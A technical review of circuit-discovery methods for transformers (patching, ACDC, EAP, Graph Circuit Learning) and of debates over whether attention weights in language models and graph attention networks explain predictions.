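At every token position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each attention head or MLP block reads from the stream and adds its result without overwriting earlier ones, so a component can read the output of any earlier component, even from several layers back. The component graph therefore has a link from each component to every later one that could read its output.

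An attention head reads from the stream to compute its queries, keys and values. The queries and keys determine which tokens it attends to, and the values determine what it copies from them. The graph has one node for each of these three reads and one for the head's output. An MLP block has one node for reading and one for writing. The graph of a transformer with two layers of four heads therefore has 8 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 36 nodes, or 38 with the input and the final output, and 110 links. Eight of the 25 cases that Tan and colleagues used for training have this size.

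The signal on a link is called its message. If $a_s$ holds the sender's activations, the message is

$$m_e = W_{\text{read}}\, W_{\text{write}}\, a_s,$$

where $W_{\text{write}}$ is the matrix the sender uses to write to the stream and $W_{\text{read}}$ is the matrix the receiver uses to read from it. A component's input is the sum of the messages on its incoming links, so researchers can change one message and leave the others alone.

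### Patching a link

To test a link by activation patching, researchers need a clean prompt and a corrupted one, such as the questions about the capitals of France and Italy. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the message on the link.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, but give the receiver the stored message in place of the clean one.
3. Compare the task score, such as the probability of "Paris", with the score from an ordinary clean run.

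Suppose an MLP block receives messages of 6, 1 and −2 on the clean prompt, for a total input of 5. If the first link's corrupted message is 1.5, patching that link changes the block's input to 0.5. Every later component then recalculates its output. Other components that read from the same sender still receive its clean message, so the test measures the effect of this one link rather than the whole sender.

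ACDC (automated circuit discovery) goes through the links in order and patches each one. If the output hardly changes, ACDC leaves the patch in place. Each decision depends on the earlier ones, so the tests have to run one after another.

EAP (edge attribution patching) is much faster because it uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the patches. It multiplies the change in a message by the gradient of the loss with respect to the receiver's input. If the message falls from 6 to 1.5 and the gradient is −0.2, the estimated effect is −0.2 × −4.5, a rise of 0.9 in the loss. EAP-IG, which adds integrated gradients, repeats this calculation at several points between the corrupted and clean activations and averages the results.

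*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* describes a trade-off between speed and faithfulness in methods for finding circuits. Its own method uses fast gradient estimates to narrow the search, then learns a mask over the remaining links. The paper reports that this method was 46% faster than its baselines, with no loss of faithfulness.

### Links that have to be judged together

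All these methods give each link its own score, which causes problems when two links carry the same information. Suppose the task score is 0.9 if either link is intact and 0.1 if neither is. Patching link $e_1$ alone has no effect, and neither does patching $e_2$ alone, but patching both lowers the score by 0.8. The interaction is the joint effect minus the two separate effects:

$$I(e_1, e_2) = -0.8 - 0 - 0 = -0.8.$$

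If the model needed both links instead, patching either one alone would lower the score by 0.8, and so would patching both. The interaction would be −0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 0.8. Patching the links one at a time would identify both, but adding their separate effects would count the same loss twice.

ACDC would find only one of the redundant links. Patching $e_1$ would not change the score, so ACDC would leave that patch in place. Patching $e_2$ would then lower the score, so ACDC would keep $e_2$. Testing the links in the opposite order would give a circuit with $e_1$ instead, which can also produce the behaviour.

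To see what the gradient methods would do, let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths of the two clean messages, from 0 (patched) to 1 (intact), and let the task score be

$$0.9 - 0.8(1-a)(1-b).$$

The gradient with respect to $a$ is $0.8(1-b)$, which is zero when $b$ is 1. EAP would therefore give both links a score of zero. If EAP-IG lowered the two strengths together, the gradient would rise from 0 to 0.8, with an average of 0.4. Each link would then get a score of −0.4, so EAP-IG would find both. But two independent links that each added 0.4 to the task score would also get −0.4, so the scores can't show that either link could replace the other.

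A graph network can use one link's features when it scores another. This example might still be hard for GCL, because its gradients come only from the clean run, where they are zero for both links. It would have to detect the redundancy from the messages and from similar arrangements in its training data. Tan and colleagues present such interactions as one reason to use a graph network, but don't claim to have shown that they are the only reason message passing helps.

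### How GCL scores a link

GNNs usually describe nodes, but a circuit is a set of links. GCL's main version therefore converts the component graph into a line graph, in which each original link becomes a node. It connects two of these nodes if one link leads into a component and the other leads out of the same component.

A simplified example has an input, a head A, an MLP block B and an output, with the head's three reads counted as one. There are six links: input→A, input→B, A→B, input→output, A→output and B→output. The line graph has one node for each link, and input→A connects to both A→B and A→output because a signal can pass from it to either of them. Input→B and A→B aren't connected because both end at B, so no signal passes between them. But both connect to B→output, and GCL sends messages in both directions, so these two links can exchange information through B→output in two rounds.

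Each node of the line graph starts with six features: the sender's clean and corrupted activations, the clean and corrupted messages, the gradient at the receiver, and that gradient translated back to the sender. For example, if a sender's only activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one, and the two matrices together multiply it by 3, the messages are 6 and 1.5. A gradient of −0.2 at the receiver becomes −0.6 at the sender. EAP's estimate uses only the two messages and the receiver's gradient, so a GCL network could learn to compute something similar before it uses information from any other link.

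These features are usually lists of numbers whose length depends on the transformer. A small attention-based network converts each list to a fixed length, with a learned label for each of the six types, so the same GNN can work on transformers of different widths.

The GNN then processes a separate copy of the graph for every token position in every pair of prompts. GCL pools the results across positions and then across prompt pairs, which leaves one list of numbers per link. A final linear layer and a sigmoid turn each list into an estimated probability that the link belongs to the circuit.

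Training compares these scores with the known circuits. Since most links are outside the circuit, a network could get a low average error by rejecting every link. GCL prevents this by giving more weight to the links in the circuit. If 5 of 110 links belong to the circuit, each of those 5 counts 21 times as much as each of the other 105.

Tan and colleagues adapt PGExplainer so that its MLP scores each link from fixed features computed from the transformer's weights, instead of from a GNN's embeddings. Links that the mask drops carry their corrupted signals. Unlike GCL, this method doesn't need known circuits for training.

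### Results on 16 new cases

The cases are transformers trained to carry out short programs in a prescribed way, so their circuits are known. Tan and colleagues used 25 cases to choose among 46 versions of GCL and to train the chosen one, then tested it on 16 other cases. They did not split cases with similar programs or matching circuits between the two sets.

The selected version had a median AUROC of 0.946, which fell to 0.926 without message passing. The adapted PGExplainer scored 0.950. When the older methods were rerun on the same cases, EAP-IG had the highest median, followed by PGExplainer and then GCL.

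Most of GCL's performance therefore doesn't depend on the graph. The version without message passing still had all six features for each link, including gradients that already reflect what the rest of the transformer does. The difference of 0.020 is also not much larger than the standard deviation between training runs, which was about 0.014 for each version. Message passing made a larger difference in cross-validation on the 25 training cases, where the score was 0.942 with it and 0.881 without it.

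The ranking of the methods depends on how the researchers computed AUROC. Their main evaluation uses only ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the links. In a graph with 110 links, the three smallest sizes amount to less than one link, and no size falls between 50% and 100%. If the circuit is a single link and straight lines join the measured points, an explainer gets an AUROC of about 0.25 whether it ranks that link 56th or last. With every possible cut-off, it would get 0.50 for ranking the link 56th and 0 for ranking it last.

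Tan and colleagues repeated the evaluation at every cut-off. The table's first column gives the results, and the other two give stricter measures of whether the top-ranked links are correct. Average precision is the share of links ranked so far that are correct, averaged over the points where the ranking reaches a true link.

| Method | Median AUROC, every cut-off | Mean average precision | Median share of correct links in a circuit no larger than the true one |
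|---|---|---|---|
| GCL | 0.945 | 0.489 | 53% |
| GCL without message passing | 0.858 | 0.379 | 38% |
| Adapted PGExplainer | 0.887 | 0.553 | 50% |
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.581 | 71% |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.487 | 60% |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.615 | 58% |

PGExplainer drops from slightly above GCL to well below it, and ACDC, EAP-IG and EAP all have higher medians than both. Cross-validation selected a different version of GCL for the first column than for the others. EAP's mean AUROC was lower than GCL's (0.896 against 0.914) despite its higher median, so EAP probably does very badly on a few cases.

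ACDC and EAP-IG also do better on the stricter measures. When Tan and colleagues ran the transformers on each method's chosen links and patched the rest, the links chosen by ACDC and EAP-IG preserved the original behaviour better than those chosen by GCL or PGExplainer. But message passing helped more on the stricter measures than in the main comparison, raising the share of correct links from 38% to 53%.

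GCL's main potential advantage is that it takes little computation on each new case. It needs a fixed number of runs of the transformer, whereas ACDC needs a separate test for each link it examines and PGExplainer needs a new round of training. EAP-IG has to repeat its gradient calculation at several points. But EAP takes about as much computation as GCL's first stage alone and needs neither training nor known circuits. Tan and colleagues don't claim that GCL takes less computation than EAP.

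GCL could also be combined with these methods. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) investigate whether combining two or more circuit-finding methods, for example by merging their scores for each link, improves the result. A graph network could take several of these scores as extra features and learn when each is reliable, but it would need labelled circuits to learn from.

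### Does graph attention help?

GCL offers an unusually direct test of graph attention because Tan and colleagues tried four kinds of message passing in the same system. DirGCN uses fixed weights, like any GCN, while DirGAT learns them with GAT layers. Both treat the two directions of a link separately, which is what "Dir" refers to.

They also tried two ways of training on attention heads. In joint training, the score for the whole connection is the highest of the scores for the head's queries, keys and values. In separate training, each of the three scores has to match the label by itself. The table gives AUROC for the line graph.

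| Message passing | Training | Cross-validation | Held-out mean | Held-out median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirGCN | Joint | 0.942 | 0.903 | 0.946 |
| DirGCN | Separate | 0.918 | 0.872 | 0.893 |
| DirGAT | Joint | 0.934 | 0.865 | 0.903 |
| DirGAT | Separate | 0.934 | 0.898 | 0.932 |

DirGCN with joint training did best on all three measures, so learned attention brought no benefit here. With joint training, DirGAT's median varied widely between training runs (standard deviation 0.054) and was lower than the 0.918 it scored without message passing. With separate training, DirGAT did better than DirGCN.

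The difference between the best versions, 0.942 against 0.934, is too small to show that attention is harmful. Without message passing, a GAT has no neighbours to weigh, yet the cross-validation scores of the four kinds of network still varied by more than that, from 0.876 to 0.892 with joint training. When the researchers used every cut-off, cross-validation selected DirGAT with separate training, the version in the first column of the earlier table.

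Attention looks better in some results on the original component graph, where DirGAT with joint training had a held-out median of 0.953 and a mean of 0.929, both higher than the selected DirGCN's. However, its cross-validation score was only 0.903, so nobody would have chosen it without seeing the test results. Its test result is also probably partly luck, because it was the best of 46 versions on 16 cases.

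The same DirGAT scored 0.900 in cross-validation with no connections and 0.923 when every component could exchange messages with every other. The transformer's actual pathways were therefore less useful to it than a graph containing all possible connections. This may be because attention can pick out useful connections by itself, in which case following the transformer's structure would give no advantage. On the line graph, however, the real connections raised DirGAT's cross-validation score from 0.892 to 0.934.

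### Why the August results were different

In an earlier version of the work, from August 2026, Tan and colleagues reported lower figures, with a median AUROC of 0.902 for GCL, 0.825 without message passing and 0.858 for PGExplainer. These figures come from a different set of 16 held-out cases.

They also changed how they chose the best version. In August they compared 14 versions on the held-out cases and reported the one with the highest median. Cross-validation alone would have selected another version, which scored 0.876. In the later study they chose the main version by cross-validation, so its score of 0.946 is a fairer estimate even though it is higher.

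Tan and colleagues also rebuilt the collection of cases, removing 48 of the original 92 because each had the same circuit as one of eight others. This helped reduce the number of cases for training and selection from 50 to 25. In the August test set, at least half of the circuits consisted of a single link, so the AUROC for each of those cases depended entirely on where that link ranked.

They also added new kinds of message passing, including DirGCN and DirGAT. We therefore can't use the rise from 0.902 to 0.946 to measure how much the method improved. PGExplainer's score rose even more, from 0.858 to 0.950, which suggests that the new cases and new scoring account for much of the change.

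The baseline scores also changed. In August, Tan and colleagues used published results, which gave median AUROCs of 0.959 for ACDC, 0.910 for EAP-IG and 0 for EAP. An AUROC of 0 means every true link ranks below every false one, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. EAP scored 0.960 in the rerun with every cut-off. The published score of 0 may come from a problem in applying or scoring EAP, and comparisons that rely on it would make newer methods look better than they are.

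### Limits on larger models

The largest test graph has 128 nodes and 1,520 links, and the largest training graph has only 56 nodes and 262 links. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, would have 602 nodes and 32,491 links counted the same way. Its line graph would have about four million connections, compared with about 37,000 for the largest test graph. GCL would also need a copy for every token position in every pair of prompts.

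The 25 training cases fall into only seven groups of related programs or circuits, and eight of the cases belong to one group. The test transformers also lack normalization layers. In most language models, these layers rescale the residual stream before it enters each component, so the matrices on a link determine its message only up to a factor that changes with the input.

GCL's most serious limit is that it needs known circuits to learn from, and there is no established way to obtain a provably correct or unique circuit for an ordinary language model. Researchers could use ACDC's circuits as labels, but GCL would then learn to reproduce ACDC's mistakes, including keeping only one of two redundant links. It might still be useful as a faster approximation of ACDC. Otherwise, GCL has to be trained on artificial transformers, on the assumption that circuits in ordinary ones look similar. Tan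 and colleagues haven't tested this assumption, and they limit their conclusions to models whose circuits are known by construction.

### A graph attention network for billion-parameter models

In *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) report extracting circuits from models with up to 70 billion parameters, using a system called HAGD that includes a graph attention network.

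HAGD starts with an attribution graph of learned features, like the one in CodeCircuit. It groups closely connected features into "supernodes", then groups those again until the graph is small. The GAT estimates the probability that each supernode belongs to the circuit, so that the search can focus on splitting the likely ones into their parts. Finally, HAGD removes features from the proposed circuit one at a time and discards any whose removal has little effect on the model's loss.

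The GAT therefore guides the search but doesn't determine the final circuit. However, if the search skips a low-scoring supernode, it also misses any important feature inside it. The later tests remove features from the proposed circuit, so they can't recover one that the search missed.

The attention formula in the paper also has a problem. For a node $v$ with neighbours $u$, it is

$$\alpha_{uv} = \frac{\exp\big(a^\top[z_u \,\|\, z_v]\big)}{\sum_{w} \exp\big(a^\top[z_w \,\|\, z_v]\big)},$$

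where $z$ is a node's current state. Uddin and colleagues describe this as the standard GAT, but it lacks the LeakyReLU. If we split $a$ into $a_1$ for the neighbour and $a_2$ for the node itself, every term contains the factor $\exp(a_2^\top z_v)$, which cancels:

$$\alpha_{uv} = \frac{\exp(a_1^\top z_u)}{\sum_{w} \exp(a_1^\top z_w)}.$$

The weights thus don't depend on the receiving node's state. Two supernodes with the same neighbours would give those neighbours identical weights, even if one supernode handled grammar and the other arithmetic. If the code follows the formula, this is a weaker form of attention than the original GAT's.

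The training labels come from exhaustive searches on small models or from experts who mark circuits by hand. Exhaustive search is possible only for very small graphs. Expert labels record the experts' beliefs about the circuit, which are hard to check independently.

Uddin and colleagues prove that their search takes on the order of $n^2 \log n$ steps for a graph with $n$ nodes, compared with $2^n$ for trying every subset. ACDC doesn't try every subset either, so this comparison doesn't show an advantage over existing methods. The proof also covers only the number of steps, not whether the search finds the right circuit.

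Circuits for modular arithmetic reportedly preserved up to 91% of the model's behaviour, and the range for algorithmic tasks in general was 82% to 97%. This measure divides the circuit's accuracy by the full model's accuracy, so it doesn't require the two to give the same answers. If the model is right on 80% of questions and the circuit on 72%, the ratio is 90%, but the two would agree on only 52% of questions if they never got the same one wrong.

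Earlier researchers had found circuits for modular arithmetic in small transformers, but we can't infer from those what the correct circuit is in a 70-billion-parameter model. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that it is circular to find and validate a circuit with the same kind of removal test. The reported percentages also describe the whole system, so we can't tell from them whether its GAT chooses supernodes better than a simple rule would, such as taking those with the strongest attributions. GCL was tested on much smaller models, but the evidence for it is stronger because the tests included known circuits, cases held back from training and a version without message passing.

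### Reusing circuits in other ways

Tan and colleagues describe several other methods from 2026 that also try to reuse what they learn from one circuit to find another. MechRL uses reinforcement learning to train a policy for finding circuits, with rewards based on interventions in the model. The trained policy can search for the circuit behind a new behaviour without further training. Because the rewards come from the model's response to interventions, MechRL doesn't need labelled circuits as GCL does, but it can learn only what those interventions test.

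Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment learns to convert importance scores for the components of one model into scores for another. It tests the converted scores by measuring how well the components they select preserve the second model's behaviour. Universal Circuits looks for features that several image models share and builds circuits from them, so it can separate the parts of a circuit that recur across models from those found in only one.

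*From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory* (Aljaafari, 2026) compares circuits using logical rules learned from examples. These rules separated different kinds of circuit substantially better than standard graph similarity measures or lists of features did, and Aljaafari reports that they support transfer across model sizes and families. They also distinguished tasks a model performs by copying through its attention heads from tasks in which MLP blocks link pieces of information. A GCL score only estimates whether a link belongs to a circuit, so finding out what the circuit does would still require this kind of analysis.

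## Do attention weights show what mattered?

At best, the attention weights of a trained explainer show how the explainer reached its own output. Using them as evidence about the target network requires two inferences.

Suppose a GAT version of Graph Circuit Learning is scoring one link in a transformer and gives a neighbouring link an attention weight of 0.8. This may suggest that the neighbour's message had a large effect on the score. To check, researchers would change that message inside the GAT and see whether the score moves more than it does after an equal change to the message from a low-weight neighbour.

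The other inference is that the transformer itself combines the signals on the two links. Changing the GAT can't test this, since the GAT might rely on the neighbour only because the two links often belonged to the same circuit in its training cases. Researchers would have to patch the two links in the transformer, separately and together, and measure whether the effects interact.

When a GAT explains its own predictions, only the inference from its weights to its output is needed. Even that one is in dispute.

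### A large weight can go with a small contribution

An attention weight multiplies a neighbour's message, so the neighbour's contribution to a node's new state depends on both. In the first example of a GAT layer, the attention weights were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the messages were instead 0, 1 and 5, the contributions would be 0, 0.24 and 0.45, and ranking the neighbours by contribution would reverse their ranking by weight.

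A neighbour's contribution also differs from the effect of removing it. If we delete the first neighbour, the softmax raises the other two weights to 0.73 and 0.27, and the sum goes from 0.69 to 2.08. The first neighbour's message was zero, but its weight made the other two weights smaller.

Real messages are lists of numbers, and *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions a correction by Kobayashi and colleagues that accounts for the magnitude of these lists. The correction deals with the first problem but not the second, and it can't show whether later layers use what the message added.

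### Jain and Wallace's tests

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention in language networks that came before today's transformers. Their main model is a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads text in both directions and computes a state for each word. An attention layer takes a weighted sum of these states, and a final layer turns the sum into a prediction.

"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the output with respect to the word, and the change in the output when the word is left out (the leave-one-out score). On film reviews from IMDB, Kendall's τ between attention and gradients was about 0.44. On a task with newsgroup posts, it was 0.07 for one class and 0.21 for the other. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed better with each other than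 either did with attention.

Agreement between attention weights and gradients was much higher in a simpler model that processes each word separately, at about 0.67 on IMDB and 0.77 on the newsgroup posts. Part of this increase comes from how Jain and Wallace computed the gradients. They held the attention weights fixed, so in this model each word's gradient contains its attention weight as a factor. But attention also agreed better with the leave-one-out scores, which don't use gradients, by about 0.375 on average.

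A likely reason is that a BiLSTM's state for one word also contains information about the words around it. A high weight at the position of "waste" applies to that mixed state, not to the word alone. The same happens in a GAT after its first layer.

Jain and Wallace then asked whether different weights would have changed the prediction. They kept the BiLSTM's states fixed and shuffled the weights 100 times for each text. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping a text classifier's output within 0.01 of the original. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative ones emphasised "was", with practically the same output. They often found such alternatives, even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words. For patients whom the model classified as diabetic, however, changing the weights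 usually changed the output, probably because a few words in the notes were decisive.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but dispute the test with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace set the weights by hand, separately for each text, while a real model computes them with parameters trained jointly with the rest of the model. Alternatives are also easy to find when a classifier reduces a 179-word review to one number. The MotifExplainer example showed this with only three weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention can provide an explanation even if other explanations exist.

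They proposed several tests of their own. In one, they trained the BiLSTM with equal attention weights for all words, to see whether it needed attention. In another, they gave the BiLSTM's learned attention weights to a simple network that processes each word separately, to see whether the weights were useful outside the original model. They also trained an adversary, a complete second model, to match the original's outputs with different attention weights. The table gives F1 scores on two tasks with hospital notes (Diabetes and Anemia) and two with film reviews (SST and IMDb).

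| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, the BiLSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
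| Simple network, the adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

With equal attention weights, the model did almost as well on SST, and the difference on two news datasets was less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that such datasets can't settle the question, because there is no reason to interpret attention in a model that doesn't need it. They also retrained the BiLSTM from different random starting points. Its weights stayed similar on SST but varied widely for patients without diabetes, so finding very different weights in that group is less surprising than it seems.

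The adversary succeeded to a considerable extent. On all four datasets, some version of it matched the original's F1 score with clearly different weights, though usually less extreme ones than Jain and Wallace had found. But the adversary's weights were poor guides for the simple network on every dataset except Anemia. (On Diabetes, the version used for this test was itself less accurate than the original, with an F1 score of 0.690, which may account for part of the drop.)

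The simple network's results show that the original BiLSTM's weights pick out words that are informative about the label, but not how the BiLSTM used those words. The adversary's weights might accurately reflect how the adversary works, because its recurrent layers could have moved the useful information to other positions. The two models can give the same answers in different ways, so the adversary's existence doesn't prove that the original's weights misrepresent how the original works.

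Jain and Wallace's correlation results therefore still hold, as does their warning against treating a map of attention weights as the only explanation of a prediction. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are not a ground truth and that a trained attention layer might never produce their alternative weights. The part of the reply that still holds is its claim that learned weights are not arbitrary on tasks that need them. Neither paper establishes whether the words with high weights caused the prediction.

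*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes a more direct test by Serrano and Smith, who removed words and recorded how quickly the model changed its decision. Ranking words by attention weight combined with its gradient identified the important ones better than ranking by attention weight alone. This fits the arithmetic above, since the gradient contains some of the information that the weight leaves out.

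People still use attention as an explanation, sometimes with a check of this kind. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents a model that highlights sentences in legal cases according to their attention scores, and tests whether removing the highest-scoring sentences changes the predictions.

Average attention weights can also be nearly the same whether a language model follows an instruction or breaks it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies prompts that tell a model not to use a certain word. When the model was most inclined to use the word, its average attention to the word in the instruction was 0.012 if it complied and 0.011 if it didn't. Average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 either way. These are averages over heads, so they could hide differences in a few heads.

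### Static attention in the original GAT

GATs have a further limitation that comes from their scoring formula. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, split the learned list $a$ into a part $a_1$ for the node being updated and a part $a_2$ for its neighbour:

$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(a_1^\top W h_i + a_2^\top W h_j\big).$$

For a given node $i$, the first term is the same for every neighbour. LeakyReLU and softmax both preserve order, so the ranking of the neighbours depends only on $a_2^\top W h_j$, which doesn't involve node $i$. If two nodes have the same neighbours, their attention weights must rank those neighbours in the same order. Brody and colleagues call this static attention.

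If three neighbours have second-term values of 2, 1 and 0, a node whose own term is 0 gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. For a node whose own term is −3, the sums are −1, −2 and −3. LeakyReLU turns these into −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6, which give weights of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. These weights are more even, but their order is the same, as it would be for any other node.

In a GAT, the neighbour with the top attention weight may rank first for every node it is linked to, so its weight doesn't necessarily mean it was especially relevant to any one of them. Having several heads helps because each has its own ranking, but each ranking is still the same for all nodes.

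Brody and colleagues' alternative, GATv2, uses the same operations in a different order:

$$e_{ij} = a^\top\, \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(W[h_i \,\|\, h_j]\big).$$

Because $a$ now comes after the LeakyReLU, the two nodes' features can interact. For example, let every node have one feature with value 1 or −1. Let $W$ produce the two numbers $h_i + h_j$ and $-(h_i + h_j)$, and let $a$ add them after the LeakyReLU. Two nodes with the same value get a score of 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, and two with different values get 0. Every node therefore ranks neighbours with its own value first, which a single GAT head can't do.

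*How Attentive Are Graph Attention Networks?* compares GAT with GATv2 on a lookup task. Each graph has two rows of nodes. Nodes in the first row have a letter and a number, while nodes in the second have only a letter. Each node in the second row is linked to every node in the first and has to find the number that goes with its letter. A GAT with one head couldn't learn even its training examples. With eight heads, it learned them but did poorly on new graphs. GATv2 reached 100% accuracy on both training and new graphs with one head, even with 100 letters. It also outperformed GAT on 12 standard benchmarks.

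In GATv2, a weight can depend on both nodes, but it still doesn't measure how much a neighbour contributes to the output. That contribution also depends on the size of the message being weighted and on whether later layers use it.

### Weights across several layers

In the earlier example of node 27, averaging a link's weights over the layers gave the link too high a score. Shin and colleagues' attribution method, GAtt, instead follows the computation tree, which shows every route by which information reaches the node whose prediction is being explained.

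Averaging can produce much larger errors for distant links. Suppose a GAT has two layers, and information from node 70 can reach node 27 only through node 40. The link from 70 to 40 has a weight of 0.1 in the first layer and 0.9 in the second, so its average is 0.5. But the second-layer message updates node 40 too late to reach node 27, so only the first-layer weight can matter. If the link from 40 to 27 has a second-layer weight of 0.25, GAtt's score for the link from 70 to 40 is 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.025.

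In general, let $A^{(l)}$ be the table of attention weights in layer $l$, and let $v$ be the node to be explained. In a network with $L$ layers, the score for the link from $j$ to $i$ is

$$\phi^v_{ij} = \sum_{m=1}^{L} \big[A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(m+1)}\big]_{vi}\ \alpha^{(m)}_{ij}.$$

The product in brackets gives the total weight of all routes from node $i$ after layer $m$ to node $v$ after the last layer. For the last layer there is nothing to multiply, so a link counts only if it leads directly into $v$. GAtt needs no training, but it multiplies weights rather than messages, so a link can score highly even when its message is close to zero.

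Shin and colleagues tested whether these attribution scores predict the effect of reducing the attention on a link. They set the link's raw attention score to zero before the softmax and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. The table gives the range of correlations between the attribution scores and these drops across seven datasets, for networks with two or three layers.

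| Network | GAtt | Averaging over layers |
|---|---|---|
| GAT | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0.05 to 0.37 |
| GATv2 | 0.03 to 0.27 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

Following the routes made a large difference for GAT. An ablation on three of the datasets suggests that counting every route and reducing a link's weight by what happens later on the route both matter. For a three-layer GAT on Pubmed, a citation network, the full method reached a correlation of 0.85, which fell to 0.42 without the reduction. None of the variants replaced the learned weights with equal ones, so the ablation doesn't show how much of the result comes from a link's position alone.

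The test also somewhat favours attention. Raw scores have no natural zero, since adding the same number to all of them leaves the weights unchanged. With raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, setting the first to zero lowers its weight from 0.67 to 0.21, while setting the third to zero changes nothing. The test therefore tends to change high-attention links more, which could produce some correlation by itself. This can't explain the gain over averaging, though, because both methods use the same weights.

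For GATv2, GAtt's scores correlate too weakly with the size of links' effects to support Shin and colleagues' general conclusion that attention-based GNNs are "highly explainable". This may be because raw scores in GATv2 can be strongly negative, and setting one of those to zero increases the link's weight. GAtt still ranked the links that changed GATv2's prediction fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.64 and nearly 1. However, GATv2's more flexible attention did not make its weights easier to interpret.

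On two artificial datasets where the relevant links are known, GAtt's AUROC was between 0.86 and 1.00, compared with 0.47 to 0.88 for averaging. In one, the network has to find how far each node is from the nearest infected node, so the correct explanation is the path between the two nodes.

### MEGAN builds attention into its explanation

Another approach is to make the explanation part of the network's own calculation. *MEGAN* (Teufel, Torresi and colleagues, 2022) does this with GATv2 layers for predictions about whole graphs, such as how well a molecule dissolves in water. It uses a separate head for each kind of evidence, so when predicting solubility it has one head for the parts of the molecule that raise solubility and another for the parts that lower it.

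For head $k$, the importance of a link is

$$I^{k}_{ij} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{l} e^{(l,k)}_{ij}\Big),$$

where $e^{(l,k)}_{ij}$ is the raw attention score in layer $l$ and $\sigma$ is a sigmoid. MEGAN pools these values at each node and multiplies the result by another learned score to get the node's importance, $v_i^k$. It then uses the importances as weights when it combines the final node states:

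$$h^{(k)} = \sum_i v_i^k\, h_i.$$

The prediction depends only on these sums, so changing a node's importance directly changes the input to the final part of the network. This ties importance to the prediction more closely than in an ordinary GAT, where people read the weights afterwards.

The method still has gaps. Message passing spreads information between nodes, so a node with zero importance can still affect the prediction through its neighbours. The method also calculates link importances from raw scores rather than attention weights. In a one-layer network, raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give importances of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50. Subtracting 3 from each score changes the importances to 0.27, 0.12 and 0.05 but leaves the attention weights the same. A link's importance therefore doesn't measure how much of its message got through.

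Teufel and colleagues also train MEGAN to approximate the answer using only the sum of the node importances, in order to give each head its intended meaning. They train one head on graphs with values below a chosen reference and the other on graphs with values above it. A node can therefore get a high importance because it helps this simplified calculation, which fits best when a graph's value depends on how many motifs of each kind it contains.

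They tested this on 5,000 artificial graphs in which red motifs raise the correct value and blue ones lower it. MEGAN with two heads reached an AUROC of 0.94 for finding the relevant nodes and 0.85 for the links. GNNExplainer scored 0.70 and 0.52 when it had to find both kinds of motif without telling them apart, but it was explaining a different network. Training MEGAN on the correct explanations as well raised both of its scores to 0.99. This shows that MEGAN can learn to produce the explanations people want, but it doesn't show that MEGAN relies on them.

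Teufel and colleagues got their better evidence by switching off one head's importances in the final sum. The prediction usually moved in the expected direction, such as upwards when they removed the negative evidence. This supports the meaning assigned to each head as a whole, but it doesn't test whether the individual nodes it highlights are the right ones. They also report rare training runs in which the two heads swapped meanings, so users need to repeat the check for every trained model.

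*Mitigating Molecular Aggregation in Drug Discovery with Predictive Insights from Explainable AI* (2023) applies MEGAN to molecules that clump together, and describes part of the training as aligning the attention masks with human expectations. This makes the masks more plausible, but an explainer can learn to satisfy such training in ways that make the masks less faithful.

### Attention that departs from the graph

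Unlike MEGAN and ordinary GATs, graph transformers can let every node attend to every other, so their attention might show which connections are useful to the network. *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* (El, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) summarises this attention in a single graph by averaging the heads in each layer and multiplying the resulting matrices across layers, which gives $A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$ for two layers.

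The product leaves out information that passes through without any attention weight, because each layer in their networks adds the attention result to the node's previous state. Suppose node 1 puts all its attention on node 2 in the second layer, and node 2 puts all its attention on node 3 in the first. The attention graph then shows node 1 receiving everything from node 3. But node 1 also receives node 2's original state and keeps its own.

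El and colleagues compared four types of network on seven datasets. One uses fixed weights on the input graph's links, like a GCN, and one learns the weights on these links, like a GAT. The other two attend to all nodes, one freely and one with a preference for nearby nodes. When attention was not restricted to these links, the attention graph differed substantially from the input graph, both on datasets where linked nodes usually belong to the same class and on datasets where they usually don't.

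On Cora, the networks restricted to citation links were the most accurate, so those links were useful for the task. But networks with unrestricted attention did not recover them, so a connection missing from an attention graph may still be important. On the datasets where linked nodes usually differ in class, different types of network reached similar accuracy with distinct attention graphs, so we can't predict the attention pattern from accuracy.

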